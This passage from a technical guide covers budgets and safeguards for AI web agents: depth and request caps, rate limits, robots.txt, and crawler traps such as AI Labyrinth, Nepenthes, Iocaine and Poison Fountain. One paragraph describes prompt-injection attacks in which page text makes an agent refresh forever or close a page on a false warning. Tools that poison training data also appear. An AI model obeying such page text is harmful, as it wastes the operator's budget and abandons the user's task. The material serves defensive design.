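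The harness therefore has to record where each address came from. Some of this information is easy to get if the agent uses a browser. *Package org.gnome.webkit*, the documentation for a programming interface to the WebKit browser engine, lists the reasons the engine can report for loading a page: a clicked link, a submitted or resubmitted form, a move back or forward, a reload, or "other". A typed address would presumably come under "other", so the harness would have to identify it from the agent's own tool calls.

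With that record, the harness could assign depths as follows:

| Where the address came from | Depth |
|---|---|
| The user's message | 0 |
| A link on a page | That page's depth plus one |
| A submitted form | The depth of the form's page plus one |
| A redirect | Unchanged, with a separate cap on redirects |
| Going back or reloading | The depth already on record |
| A search result | 1, with a cap on the number of searches |
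| A typed address that appears in the text of an earlier page | That page's depth plus one |
| A typed address that appears nowhere earlier | Refuse it, or count it as a new start with a cap |

Search results are the hardest case. To stop an agent from resetting its depth count with a new search, the harness could count each result as one link deeper than the last page the agent read. But an agent often learns the right search terms only after reading a few pages, and with a limit of 2 it would soon be unable to open anything it found. A cap on the number of searches is less strict and still limits how often the agent can reset the count.

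A harness that needs more control could record a discovery path like Heritrix's, adding the letter Q for each search. If each search continues the path of the page the agent read before it, an agent that searches, follows two links and searches again has the path QLLQ. A rule that allows at most three Qs in a path, and at most two Ls directly after each Q, would limit any path to six links.

The harness should also record every link on a page when it fetches the page, including links the agent ignores. Agents follow links in whatever order the model chooses, so they can easily reach C through B even when A links to C directly. If the harness recorded all of A's links at depth 1 when the agent read A, C has the right depth whichever route the agent takes, and D stays within the limit.

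## Limiting the number and rate of requests

A request cap is easier to enforce than a depth limit because the harness only has to keep a count, not track how the agent reached each address. But the developer first has to decide what to count, since loading a single page can take one request or dozens.

### What counts as a request

Suppose an agent requests a page that has moved. The first attempt times out. On the second, the server redirects the harness twice before returning the page. The harness uses a real browser, which then loads the page's 60 images, scripts and style files.

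| What the harness counts | Total for this page |
|---|---|
| Pages received | 1 |
| Attempts to get the page | 2 |
| Attempts and redirects | 4 |
| Every request, including the page's files | 64 |

If every page behaved like this one, a cap of 30 could mean 30 requests or 1,920, depending on the definition. The number of pages received is the best guide to the operator's token bill. The last count is closest to the load on web servers, although some of the files may come from other sites. Cloudflare lets users of its crawl service block images, fonts, stylesheets and media, and an agent that only needs text loses little by blocking them.

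A cap that counts only successful requests doesn't limit failed ones, so an agent can continue indefinitely if a site's server is down or the agent keeps guessing at addresses that don't exist. A cap on saved results has a similar weakness. In *Website crawler less outputs than requests*, the user codewithcheese.com asked Apify, which runs web scrapers for customers, why a run had handled 12 requests but saved only two results. The user had set a limit of one result, and the crawler was trying to fetch ten pages at once.

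Failures are common even in a well-run crawl. *IRLbot* (Lee, Leonard and colleagues, 2008) describes an experimental crawler at Texas A&M University that made 7.6 billion connection attempts in 41 days and received 6.38 billion web pages. Of the other 1.2 billion attempts, about 170 million got no valid reply, 964 million led to errors or redirects, and 92 million returned files that weren't web pages. The number of attempts was therefore 19% higher than the number of pages received.

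Retries can widen the gap between a cap on pages and the number of requests a crawler makes. Crawlee's *BasicCrawlerOptions*, part of the documentation for Apify's open-source crawling toolkit, gives a default of three retries per request, so a page can take four attempts. If a cap of 30 counts each page once, it allows up to 120 attempts. The Python version of Crawlee doesn't count retries that follow a change of session towards the retry limit, and has a separate setting for them.

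The safest rule is to count every request that leaves the harness toward the cap, including retries and redirects, and to set a separate cap for the extra files a browser loads. Pages served from the harness's own cache needn't count because they put no load on the site, though Scrapy includes them in its request statistics.

### How parallel workers exceed a cap

Most crawlers fetch several pages at once, which makes many caps inexact. Suppose the cap is 30 and ten workers fetch pages in parallel. Each worker checks the counter before it starts on another page, but the counter goes up only when a page arrives. A worker can therefore start a page when the counter is at 29 and nine other pages are still on their way, which brings the total to 39.

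| Event | Counter | Pages still in progress |
|---|---|---|
| The 29th page arrives, and its worker starts another | 29 | 10 |
| The 30th page arrives, and its worker stops | 30 | 9 |
| The other nine pages arrive | 39 | 0 |

The crawler fetches 39 pages. In general, with a cap of N pages and w workers, it can fetch up to N + w − 1.

In practice, crawlers can exceed their page limits. Another Apify user, beaming_gauge, complained in *Limiting scraped pages (e.g. maxCrawlPages = 30) doesn't work* that the crawler ignored its limit. Apify replied that the limit did work, but that a crawler fetching pages in parallel could not apply it precisely. O'Reilly's *How it works* describes a Scrapy crawl that parsed seven pages with a limit of five, and advises readers to treat the limit as a minimum. A count of responses can also lag behind the number of requests sent. In a sample log in Scrapy's *Extensions*,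 the crawler had made 992 requests after six minutes but received 976 responses.

Crawl4AI, an open-source crawler for AI applications, had a larger error. Harinib-Kore (2025), in *Deep crawling is exceeding the max_pages parameter*, reported getting 17 pages with a cap of 10. The maintainer found that the crawler checked the cap before each batch of addresses but counted pages while processing the results. The maintainer proposed a second check after each page, which would keep the number of results close to the cap. However, the crawler might already have requested the rest of the batch, in which case the sites would receive as many requests as before.

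The number of requests over the cap depends on the number of workers, not the size of the cap. Ten workers with a cap of 1,000 go over it by less than 1%, but fifty workers with a cap of 5 could fetch 54 pages. Agents are often closer to the second case because their caps tend to be small and a model can request several fetches in one turn. Even one extra request may matter if its URL can carry private data to an outsider.

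### Reserving a request before sending it

Apify's reply is correct for a counter that goes up only when a page arrives. A parallel crawler can still keep an exact cap if it counts each request before sending it:

1. The worker asks the harness for one unit of the budget.
2. If no units remain, the harness refuses and the worker sends nothing.
3. Otherwise, the harness subtracts a unit immediately and the worker sends the request.
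4. When the request ends, the harness settles the account. If the request went out, the harness keeps the unit, whatever the server returned. If it never went out, perhaps because robots.txt ruled out the address, the harness puts the unit back.

The check in step 2 and the subtraction in step 3 have to be one indivisible operation. Otherwise, two workers could each pass the check when one unit is left, and both would take it. With a cap of 30 and ten workers, the harness now refuses the 31st request even if none of the first 30 pages has arrived.

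Sometimes the harness can't determine whether a request was sent, for example because a worker crashed. It should then count the unit as spent, since the server may have received the request. Each retry or redirect needs a new unit, so the harness has to handle redirects itself instead of letting the download library follow them silently.

However, the agent may get fewer than 30 pages, because failed requests also use up units. A user who needs 30 pages can set two budgets, such as 30 pages and 60 requests. The harness reserves one unit from each budget for every new page. If a request fails, the harness returns the page unit but not the request unit. The job ends when either budget runs out.

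The same method works for tokens, except that the size of a page is unknown in advance. The harness can reserve the largest possible amount and return what the page doesn't use. If a task has 100,000 tokens left and the harness cuts off every page at 25,000, it can start four fetches at once. If the first page has an average 2,500 tokens, the harness returns 22,500 to the budget. Once fewer than 25,000 tokens remain, it can lower the cut-off for the next page instead of refusing it. Anthropic describes its fetch tool's token limit as approximate, so the developer should leave a small margin.

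The harness also has to handle failures of the counter itself. Crawl4AI's *Deep Crawling* describes a cancellation check, a function that the crawler runs before each address to find out whether to stop. If the function fails, the crawler logs a warning and continues. That is reasonable for a cancel button, but a spending limit should refuse every request until the counter is available again. The count should also survive a restart. Crawl4AI can save the number of pages crawled with the rest of its progress, so a crawl that resumes after a crash can continue from the saved count.

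### Caps per task, site and period

A cap on the whole task limits the total number of pages but doesn't divide them among the sites. The user pai911, in *Can I limit the max number of pages to crawl*, gave Apify's crawler ten home pages and one total cap, and found that it crawled more pages on some sites than on others. For an agent that compares ten suppliers, this could mean reading 80 pages about the first and none about the last. A separate cap for each site prevents that, and *scrapy-count-filter*, an add-on for Scrapy, provides one. If a site has only three pages, part of its share can go unused, so the harness could reassign the remainder to the other sites in a second round.

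The opposite mistake is to share a counter by accident. In *Does CheerioCrawler shares global state among its instances?*, the user secure-lavender ran several Crawlee crawlers for different websites, each meant to have its own limit. Instead, they shared one count and all stopped when the total reached 50. For an agent that starts sub-agents, however, the operator usually needs one shared budget.

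Caps per period matter for agents that run on a schedule. An agent capped at 50 pages per run can fetch 1,200 pages a day if it runs every hour. Spatie's *Setting crawl limits* describes separate page and time limits for a single run and for all runs together. Anthropic's fetch cap applies to each API request, so a task that takes ten requests, with a cap of five fetches each, could include 50 fetches. The harness would have to keep its own total to prevent this.

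Requests also differ greatly in size, so a careful operator adds a cap on bytes or tokens. A byte cap limits network traffic, but controlling the bill takes a token cap, because many servers compress pages before sending them. In the IRLbot crawl, compressed pages expanded to about five times their size on average. At that ratio, a cap of 10 megabytes received could let through 50 megabytes of text, or roughly 12.5 million tokens by Anthropic's estimate for web pages. The harness should apply the byte cap while the page is still arriving, since a server may not send the size beforehand.

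### Limiting the rate

An agent capped at 100 requests may still send them all in one second, which could overload a small server. A rate limit spaces them out. According to Olston and Najork, most crawlers never have two requests to the same server in progress at once. They also describe a more cautious rule, in which the crawler waits, for example, ten times as long as the last download took. If a page takes 0.2 seconds, the crawler waits two seconds, and if the server slows down and takes three seconds, the crawler waits 30. The crawler therefore occupies the server for at most about an eleventh of the time.

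IRLbot waited 40 seconds between requests to the same little-known site. It also waited one second between requests to the same physical server, because a server may host thousands of sites and could crash if a crawler visited them all at once. Commercial services are much faster. Cloudflare's crawler waits half a second between requests to a domain unless the site specifies otherwise. AWS's *WebCrawlerLimits* allows the crawler in Amazon's Bedrock AI service to fetch up to 300 pages a minute from each host.

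| Crawler or rule | Most requests to one site in an hour |
|---|---|
| IRLbot, for a little-known site | 90 |
| Ten times the last download, if pages take 0.2 seconds | About 1,640 |
| Cloudflare, default delay | 7,200 |
| AWS, maximum rate | 18,000 |

A limit per minute doesn't necessarily prevent bursts. If the counter resets every minute, a crawler with a limit of 60 can send 60 requests in the last second of one minute and 60 more in the first second of the next. Crawlee's *Scaling crawlers* describes a setting that avoids this by spreading requests evenly over the minute, but the setting imposes no limit by default.

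An agent that fetches one page per turn is already slow, because the model needs time to read each page before it chooses the next. Rate limits matter more when the agent requests several pages at once, hands the work to a crawl tool, or is one of many agents visiting the same site.

### When the server replies "too many requests"

Site owners can also set limits, and a server typically answers requests over the limit with status code 429, "Too Many Requests". The standard that defines this code, which hjjae2 reproduces in *RFC 6585 Additional HTTP Status Codes*, gives the example of a site that allows each user 50 requests an hour and tells the client to wait 3,600 seconds. The waiting time goes in an optional field called Retry-After. The standard doesn't define how a server identifies users or counts their requests, so a harness can't work out the limit from the code alone. http.dev's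 *Retry-After* explains that servers also use the field when they are overloaded or down for maintenance.

When a server limits requests and specifies a wait, the harness should handle the wait itself. If it passes the server's reply to the model as an ordinary error, the model may request the page again at once, which uses tokens and adds to the server's load. The pause should cover the whole site, because the limit probably does too. The harness should also set a maximum wait, because a hostile or badly configured server could specify a year. If the wait is too long for the task, the harness can tell the model that the site is unavailable and let it try other sites.

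The draft internet standard *RateLimit header fields for HTTP* (Polli, Martinez and Miller, 2026) would let servers announce their limits before a client exceeds them. It defines fields for the total allowance and the amount left, which a server can express in requests, bytes or simultaneous requests. One example allows 100 requests a minute and 1,000 a day. A client sending 100 requests a minute would use up the day's allowance in ten minutes, so a harness should read both limits. The draft warns that a remaining allowance doesn't guarantee that the server will answer the next request, and it gives the Retry-After field precedence when that field conflicts with the RateLimit fields. A harness should also keep its own rate limit, because a server could announce an allowance far larger than the task needs.

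### What robots.txt says about speed

Martijn Koster came up with the idea for robots.txt in 1994 because crawlers had overwhelmed his site, according to Illyes in *The case for the Robots Exclusion Protocol*. Yet the formal standard, *RFC 9309* by Koster, Illyes and colleagues, contains no rule about speed. It defines only "allow" and "disallow" rules for addresses, and states that these are not a form of access authorization. Search Engine World's *Pop quiz hotshot* lists several directives that the standard leaves out, including Crawl-delay, Request-rate and Visit-time.

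Crawlers may still obey these extra lines if their developers choose. *What Is the Robots Exclusion Protocol?* reports that Bing and Yandex support Crawl-delay while Google ignores it. Cloudflare's crawl service obeys it. If a site asks for ten seconds between requests, the service can make at most 60,480 requests in the seven days it allows for a job, so a crawl of 100,000 pages from that site would run out of time. Crawl4AI checks robots.txt only if the developer turns the check on.

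Under the robots.txt standard, if the server answers a request for the file with an error code from 400 to 499, the crawler may treat the file as unavailable and access anything on the site. That range includes 429 ("too many requests"), so the standard, read literally, allows a crawler to access the whole site even when the server has just told it to slow down. If the code is between 500 and 599, the crawler must assume that the whole site is off limits. A sensible harness would treat a 429 the same way, at least until the waiting time is over.

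### IRLbot's budget for each domain

A fixed cap per site is awkward for a crawler that covers the whole web. Some legitimate sites have over a hundred million pages, while a spammer's server can generate just as many worthless ones. IRLbot dealt with this by giving each site a budget that depended on links from elsewhere. It applied the budget to the part of an address that somebody has to pay to register, such as amazon.com or ebay.co.uk, and to everything under it:

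1. While reading pages, the crawler recorded every link from one paid-for domain to another.
2. For each domain, it counted how many different domains linked to it. A million links from the same domain counted once.
3. It gave the 10,000 domains with the most incoming links a budget of between 10 and 10,000 pages, and every other domain a budget of 10.
4. If a domain had more addresses waiting than its budget allowed, the crawler put the extra ones in later queues, one budget's worth in each.

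The budget was renewable, so a large site could contribute far more than 10,000 pages over the whole crawl. The blog host Blogspot contributed the most, at 347,613 pages. Domains with a single incoming link contributed 1.2 pages on average, compared with about 43,000 for those with at least 512,000 incoming links.

This method resists sites that generate pages freely because extra pages don't increase the budget. The owner of example.com can create a million pages and spread them over thousands of subdomains at almost no cost, but they all share the same ten pages per round. A larger budget requires links from other domains, and a spammer who wants to supply those links has to pay to register each domain. Lee and colleagues considered counting IP addresses instead of domains but found this less effective, partly because link farms can control large blocks of addresses.

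The method can't protect a crawler from a bad page on a popular host. A worthless blog on Blogspot benefits from links to all the other blogs there, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that ranking whole domains is not enough to keep out every type of spam. A spammer with enough money could also buy links or domains. Still, the crawler delayed the extra addresses rather than deleting them, so a new site with good content could get a larger budget once other sites had linked to it.

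An agent's harness fetches too few pages to count links this way. But it can apply its per-site cap to the whole registered domain, so that a link to a new subdomain doesn't reset the request count. Hosting services need an exception because their subdomains belong to different people.

### What happens when the budget runs out

Tools behave very differently when they reach the page limit. The Bedrock crawler is the strictest, because if the number of pages exceeds the limit, the whole job fails and Bedrock stores none of them. A customer with the maximum limit of 25,000 pages could have a complete index one week and a failed update the next because a site added one page. At 300 pages a minute, fetching 25,000 pages from one host takes 83 minutes, and a failed job could waste all of that time.

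When they reach a request limit, Scrapy and Crawlee stop making new requests, let those in progress finish and keep the results. Anthropic's fetch tool instead returns an error for the refused fetch to the model, which can then answer from the pages it already has or explain what is missing.

Failing the whole job makes sense when a partial result would be misleading. If a company loads half of its policy manual into a chatbot, the chatbot may tell customers that a policy doesn't exist. An agent that has to count something, such as a manufacturer's recalls, will get the wrong total if it stops after the first 50 pages. The harness can still save the pages it has fetched, without publishing them, so that a second attempt with a higher cap doesn't have to fetch them again.

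For most research questions, a readable error is better. An agent that has found prices from eight of ten suppliers has useful results, and discarding them would make the user pay again. However, the model may write up the eight suppliers as if they were all of them, so the error message should state that the search is incomplete. The harness can also attach a list of the addresses it refused. Crawlee makes this list easy to produce because it can run a developer's function for each address it skips due to the limit.

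A model that receives this error may also try to reach the same page another way, such as through a second browsing tool or a command that downloads files, so the cap has to cover every tool that can reach the web. Including the number of remaining fetches in each result also helps, because a model told that three remain can use them on the most promising links.

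## Endless sites, accidental and deliberate

A request cap ends any crawl, but on some sites nearly all the requests go to a crawler trap, a set of pages that yields new links without end. Most traps are accidental. The classic case is a web calendar whose "next month" link never runs out, and several other ordinary website features have the same effect.

| Feature | Sample address | Where new addresses come from |
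|---|---|---|
| Calendar | example.com/calendar.php?d=13&m=8&y=2011 | Links to later and earlier dates |
| Session code | example.com/search?sessionid=6EE2BF1A | A new code for each visit |
| Filters | example.com/items.shtm?products=fish&size=tiny | Every combination of filters |
| Action link | example.com/fish?add_to_cart=true | A second address for every product page |
| Faulty link | example.com/help/help/help/contact | A path that grows with each fetch |

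Some sites put a session code, which identifies one visit, in every link. They issue a new code to any visitor who arrives without a cookie, the small record that a browser stores and sends back. A crawler that ignores cookies gets new addresses for the same pages at every fetch, so it never runs out of links to follow, even on a site of 300 pages.

Ten filters that are each on or off can give a shop's catalogue 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different addresses. If the site also lists the filters in the address in the order the visitor clicked them, there are 9,864,101. Without filters, an agent can read a catalogue of 300 products, listed 20 to a page, in 315 requests (15 listing pages and 300 product pages).

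The faulty link in the last row is missing its leading slash. Suppose the page example.com/help/contact contains a link written as "help/contact" instead of "/help/contact". A crawler reads it as relative to the current folder and requests example.com/help/help/contact. Many servers would reply that no such page exists, but if this one returns the contact page again, the same link leads to example.com/help/help/help/contact, and so on. Google warns site owners about a similar mistake.

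Google's search team reviewed the crawling problems of 2025 on its podcast, Search Off the Record (2026). According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google's Top Crawling Challenges In 2025* (2026), filters caused 50% of them, action links 25%, irrelevant additions to URLs such as session codes 10%, and WordPress plugins and widgets 5%. Calendars were also listed, without a figure. These are shares of reported issues, so they don't show how many requests each kind wastes, but filters were already "by far the most common source" of such complaints in Google's *Crawling December* (2024).

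Site owners often don't know they have a trap, because an add-on created it. Search Engine Journal's *Google's Crawl Team Filed Bugs Against WordPress Plugins* reports that WooCommerce, a shop add-on, quickly fixed its "add to cart" links after Google complained, while the maker of a calendar add-on that generates endless addresses didn't respond. Action links are especially worrying for an agent logged in to a user's account, since following one may put something in the cart.

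### Cloudflare's AI Labyrinth

Other traps are deliberate, like the tarpits that some DN42 members tried on the agent scanning their network. The one with the largest company behind it is AI Labyrinth, which Cloudflare's *Trapping misbehaving bots in an AI Labyrinth* (2025) announced on 19 March 2025. Site owners have to turn it on, and it is free. It works as follows:

1. An open-source language model writes pages on a wide range of topics in advance, and Cloudflare stores them.
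2. When Cloudflare detects what it considers unauthorised crawling of a customer's site, it inserts links to these pages into the real pages it returns.
3. Styling hides the links from people, and a "nofollow" tag asks crawlers not to follow them.
4. A visitor that follows one anyway gets a generated page, which leads to more generated pages.
5. Cloudflare records the visitor's details and uses them to improve its bot detection for other customers.

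The generated pages contain scientific facts that are unrelated to the site but real, because Cloudflare didn't want to add misinformation to the web. Cloudflare prefers serving these pages to blocking because a blocked scraper's operator learns of the detection and changes tactics. Cloudflare's current documentation, *AI Labyrinth*, confirms that the feature neither blocks nor challenges requests.

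Cloudflare argues in its announcement that no real person would go four links deep into such a maze. But according to its documentation, it logs any crawler that follows even one of the inserted links, so an agent with a depth limit of 3 could still be recorded as a bad bot.

An agent that works from screenshots normally won't see the hidden links, but one that reads the page's code or a list of extracted links may. A harness that uses a browser can drop links that are invisible on screen, although Cloudflare says it plans to make its links harder for programs to spot. Dropping every nofollow link would be safer but would exclude too many useful links, such as Wikipedia's links to outside sources, which carry the tag. A reasonable compromise is to skip nofollow links only when they lead to the same site. That would also avoid some accidental traps, because Google advises site owners to put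 the tag on links to future calendar pages.

### Nepenthes, Iocaine and what came after

404 Media's *Developer Creates Infinite Maze That Traps AI Training Bots* describes Nepenthes, which appeared in January 2025, as a program that returns page after page of random links, all leading back to itself. It deliberately sends each page very slowly. Its pseudonymous creator, Aaron B, suggests that site owners can use it to try to waste AI companies' computing power, or to flood a crawler's queue with so many false addresses that the crawler probably never reaches the real ones.

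The text resembles English but is meaningless. It comes from a Markov chain, a simple statistical model that picks each word according to how often it followed the previous word in a sample text.

Iocaine, which Gergely Nagy wrote after crawlers overloaded his own server, uses the same kind of text but sits in front of a whole website. It examines every request and decides whether the visitor gets the real page or garbage. Its most original feature, which Nagy explained on the podcast Open Source Security (2026), is a marker in every link of the maze, a string that appears nowhere else on the site. If someone later requests an address with the marker, Iocaine can assume that the address came from the maze, even if the visitor has a new network address and looks exactly like a person using Chrome. Iocaine can therefore detect sophisticated bots when they request marked addresses from lists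 they share with simple bots.

This is clever, but the assumption is weaker than Nagy suggests. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, found 4,353 distinct pages of generated text from two of Nagy's own sites in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Anyone who takes addresses from that archive could request a marked one without having entered the maze.

A third type of tool tries to mislead the reader. Poison Fountain, released in December 2025, returns code and prose that look normal but contain deliberate mistakes. Zhang and colleagues checked 322 samples by hand and found at least one defect in 68% of them. One sample was a competent baseball report about the Fort Worth Astros, a team that doesn't exist.

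### What crawlers do inside a trap

Zhang and colleagues ran a crawler on a private copy of Iocaine and on an ordinary site with pages of the same size and the same number of links. The crawl of the ordinary site finished after 395 requests. In Iocaine, the crawler found 4.37 new addresses per request and still had 5,053 addresses waiting when it reached its cap of 1,500 requests.

Commercial crawlers have done much the same on a far larger scale. For *Feeding the Crawlers*, Silvers (2026) built a fictitious company's website with tens of billions of possible pages and allowed every bot to crawl it. The site served a billion requests in five months.

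| Visitor | Requests for robots.txt | All requests |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's Qwen | 91 | 247.6 million |
| OpenAI's GPTBot | 5 | 150.7 million |
| Anthropic's ClaudeBot | 244,916 | 63.1 million |
| Google's mobile crawler | 1 | 5.5 million |
| OpenAI's ChatGPT | 6 | 9,274 |

The site had a valid robots.txt and Silvers had chosen not to block AI bots, so the numbers aren't evidence that anyone broke a rule. Judging by the numbers, though, large crawlers seem to lack a good way to detect an endless site, or don't use one. United Nations University mentions a report that OpenAI's crawler had escaped from Nepenthes. If it did, whatever let it escape didn't keep GPTBot out of Silvers's archive.

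The last row comes closest to measuring agents, since it presumably counts pages fetched on behalf of ChatGPT's users. The count is tiny, but few users have any reason to ask about a company that doesn't exist, so it may reflect their lack of interest rather than good judgement by the model.

Much of the traffic went to subdomains of the site, 16 of which received more than nine million requests each. Silvers thinks many bots treat each subdomain as a separate website with its own allowance. IRLbot's per-domain budgets were designed to avoid this weakness.

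### Five ways to recognise a trap

**A list of seen addresses** lets a crawler skip most links on the ordinary web. Ahmed, Sparkman and colleagues, in *Around the Web in Six Weeks*, calculate that only 13% of the links on each page in the IRLbot crawl were new. In a trap the list is nearly useless. Silvers's site served 969 million different addresses in about a billion requests, so even a perfect list shared by every visitor would have prevented only about 3% of the requests.

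**Address normalisation**, the rewriting step of the basic crawl loop, can undo several accidental traps. Putting filters in alphabetical order reduces the shop's 9.9 million addresses to 1,024, and deleting session codes gives the 300-page site a finite number of addresses again. But it is hard to know what is safe to delete. One of Google's examples is a forum address that ends in "referrerid=249406&threadid=535913". Deleting the referrerid changes nothing, but deleting the threadid gives every discussion in the forum the same address, so the crawler reads only one of them. Changing capital letters carries a similar risk, because /APPLE and /apple can be different pages. A harness could test a parameter by fetching a page with and without it, but this takes two requests and the result applies only to that site. Normalisation does not help against a maze in which each address has its own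 page.

**Near-duplicate detection.** The harness compares the text of pages. A common method splits each page into overlapping runs of, for example, five words, then divides the number of runs two pages share by the number of distinct runs across both. Comparing every pair of pages in full would be slow, so large crawlers use MinHash, which estimates the same ratio from a short fingerprint of each page.

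The method catches traps that reuse pages. Zhang and colleagues examined a homemade tarpit that served a small stock of pages under many addresses, and its 179 pages in Common Crawl contained only 55 different documents. The method is far less effective against Nepenthes, which generates new text for each address, and 495 of its 511 archived pages were distinct. The harness must fetch a page before it can compare it, so the check can't save that request, but it can save tokens if the harness withholds duplicates from the model.

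Discarding near-duplicate pages can also lose the data an agent was sent to collect. Suppose two product pages each have 200 overlapping five-word runs and differ only in the price. Changing that one word affects five runs, so the pages share 195 of 205 distinct runs, or 95%. If the harness treated pages with 95% overlap as duplicates, an agent collecting prices would lose the second price.

A harness can reject an address in which the same path segment appears several times, such as example.com/help/help/help/contact. This check takes little compute, needs no fetch and works well against faulty links. The threshold should be at least three occurrences, because a news site may well file its stories for 5 May under /05/05/. The rule misses calendars and filters, because they change the part of the address after the question mark. It also misses deliberate mazes, which use random words or,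 on Silvers's site, believable paths like /12/06/talent-acquisition-strategy-1083.

Unlike a crawler, an AI agent can use its model's judgement about what it reads. A capable model should recognise Markov-generated text within a paragraph, and it can tell that an essay on cell biology doesn't belong on a plumber's website. This judgement is probably the best defence against the older tarpits.

It works less well on pages designed to be believable. Zhang and colleagues gave six language models the same checklist that their human annotators had used to find defects in Poison Fountain's output. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models' agreement with the human labels ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, while the humans' agreement with one another was 0.92. Newer models may do better. But an agent asked to collect everything about Silvers's fictitious company would have no obvious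 reason to stop, because every page is on topic and each address always returns the same text.

A page can also manipulate an agent's judgement directly. *Mind the Web* (2025) describes attacks in which text on a page persuades an agent to refresh it forever. It also describes the opposite attack, in which the page shows a false error message saying that the site is no longer trustworthy and that the agent should close the page at once. An agent trained to leave suspicious sites quickly would presumably be easier to fool with this second attack.

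The harness can also check for a trap with a single request for a made-up address in the same folder as the suspicious pages. Most sites will respond that the page doesn't exist, but Poison Fountain returns generated text for every address, including robots.txt. Some legitimate but badly configured sites also return a page for any address, so getting a page back is a reason to cut the site's allowance but doesn't prove that the site is a trap.

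### Why limits still work, and what they can't save

Depth limits and request caps don't depend on what the pages contain, so a cap of 50 requests ends the visit even when every page is new and plausible. In Zhang and colleagues' test, only the cap ended the crawl of Iocaine.

An agent also needs a time limit to guard against slow traps. IRLbot gave up on a page if the server sent nothing for 60 seconds or the download took more than 180 seconds, and Ahmed and colleagues report that it abandoned about 421,000 pages for these reasons. Without a time limit, a cap of 50 requests doesn't limit how long the job takes. Even with IRLbot's limits, an agent that fetches one page at a time could spend almost two and a half hours on 50 pages that each take just under three minutes.

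Limits can't reserve a crawler's requests for real pages. Suppose a home page links first to a maze and then to nine real sections. Each section links to ten articles, and each maze page links to 12 new maze pages. A crawler capped at 50 requests that takes links in the order they appear gets very different results depending on its other settings.

| Order of fetching | Other limit | Real pages | Maze pages |
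|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first | None | 37 | 13 |
| Depth-first | None | 1 | 49 |
| Depth-first | Depth 3 | 1 | 49 |
| Depth-first | Depth 2 | 37 | 13 |
| Depth-first | Ten pages through any one home-page link | 40 | 10 |

A depth limit of 3 doesn't help here, because the maze has 157 pages within that distance and the crawler runs out of requests before it has fetched them all. Breadth-first order helps a lot. Giving each branch of the site its own small allowance of requests, as in the last row, works slightly better and doesn't require guessing the right depth. On ordinary sites, though, the best material may all be in one branch, and the allowance can run out before the agent reaches it all. The harness might therefore let the agent ask for a second allowance once it has looked at the other branches.

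Against Iocaine, this helps only some agents. The tool checks each request separately, with no record of earlier ones, so an agent that it recognises only by marked addresses still gets real pages everywhere else on the site. But if every request identifies the agent, for example by carrying the name of a known AI crawler, every address returns garbage. A limit is then useful only because it can make the agent leave early, with most of its allowance left for other sites. The harness should also mark the pages as suspect, so that the model doesn't quote them in its answer.

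### The case for traps, and who else they catch

Site owners who set traps have usually tried something gentler first. Nagy started with error pages, but some crawlers responded by disguising themselves and returning in greater numbers. They behaved better when he served them garbage with a normal success code. At the time of the interview, his server received about 260 requests per second, about 99% of them from bots in the maze.

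Blocking individual addresses doesn't work well either. The owner of a small server for friends, writing at vulpinecitrus.info (2026), counted five million bot requests in one day from just over two million network addresses, an average of about 2.5 each. One address sent more than 150,000, but most sent too few for the owner to learn much from their behaviour. The bots also harm people who don't object to AI. *Protecting Small Organizations from AI Bots with Logrip* (2025) describes a water-testing nonprofit in Ithaca, New York, that is happy to share its data. AI bots made up an estimated 80–95% of its traffic and slowed the site down for everyone else.

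So the owners have a real grievance, but it is less clear whether traps relieve it. The bots at vulpinecitrus.info kept requesting garbage until producing it used up the server's only processor. Nagy's server was offline for a few hours when bots requested marked addresses 4,000 times a second, and he recovered by cutting those connections without sending anything. He also hopes the garbage will ruin the models trained on it, but most of it probably never reaches them. In Zhang and colleagues' tests of three public filtering systems for training data, at most 6.7% of the text from Nepenthes and Iocaine survived.

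One objection to traps is that they catch agents nobody meant to punish. *Build the web for agents, not agents for the web* (2025) argues that exclusion rules in general penalise an agent helping a disabled person use the web just as they penalise a bulk crawler. Cloudflare replies that bots which respect no-crawl instructions will ignore its maze. That is a fair answer for Cloudflare's links, which carry the nofollow tag, but it doesn't hold for some other traps. The public Nepenthes maze that Zhang and colleagues examined had a robots.txt that allowed crawling. Nagy first checks whether a visitor's stated name is on a public list of AI crawlers, so a listed bot that identifies itself honestly goes straight into the maze, however slowly it crawls. Vulpinecitrus.info blocks all 256 addresses in a group when one of them requests a maze page, which can shut out people and agents who merely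 share a provider with a scraper.

Some countermeasures do more than waste time. Nagy has sent trapped visitors a script that freezes any browser based on Chrome until someone closes it. If an agent running in its user's own browser received this script, the user could lose unsaved work.

Site owners can make a trap fairer by listing it in robots.txt. YunoHost, a system for running one's own server, tells people who install Nepenthes to do this so that only crawlers that ignore the file get caught. The listing helps only agents that read the file, and *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026) found that several scraping tools that work with language models never requested it. Reading robots.txt takes one small request per site, and a harness that obeys it stays out of every trap listed there.

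## Recursion through repeated turns, retries and sub-agents

A badly built or hostile site can give an agent endless work, but an agent can also create extra work for itself. It can take far more turns than the task needs, keep retrying whatever failed, or start sub-agents that start others. A cap that applies separately to each call, run or agent doesn't prevent this, because the count starts over with each new one.

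### What a turn limit counts

Most kits for building agents have a setting that stops the loop after a certain number of turns. OpenAI's Agents SDK calls this setting "max_turns" and raises an error if the loop exceeds it, according to OpenAI's *Running agents*. Tessl's *Core agents*, a copy of the SDK's documentation, gives the default as ten turns. Anthropic's kit has no default limit.

With LangGraph, a toolkit from LangChain, a developer lays out an agent as a graph of steps. LangGraph runs the graph in rounds called super-steps and limits how many can run. Steps that run in parallel share one super-step. According to LangChain's *Graph API*, the default limit is 25 super-steps, after which the run ends with an error.

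In *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?*, the user nirgi described an agent that made 17 model calls and 60 tool calls without an error, despite a limit of 50. A reply explained that each model call takes one super-step, and so does each batch of tool calls, however many calls it contains. The run had used about 35 super-steps. By the same arithmetic, the default limit of 25 leaves room for 12 model calls with 11 batches of tool calls between them. At nirgi's average of almost four calls per batch, that comes to about 41 tool calls, but the setting doesn't limit batch size, so a model could request 100 at once.

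The number also depends on code unrelated to the web. Developers can add small functions that run before or after each model call, for example to shorten the history, and many of these use a super-step. With a limit of 50, adding one function at the start of the run and one before every model call cuts the possible model calls from 25 to 16. The reply to nirgi therefore recommends separate caps on model calls and tool calls, based on what the task needs. It also recommends setting the recursion limit at five to ten times the worst expected case, so that it only stops loops caused by bugs. This seems sensible, since few people think of a budget in super-steps.

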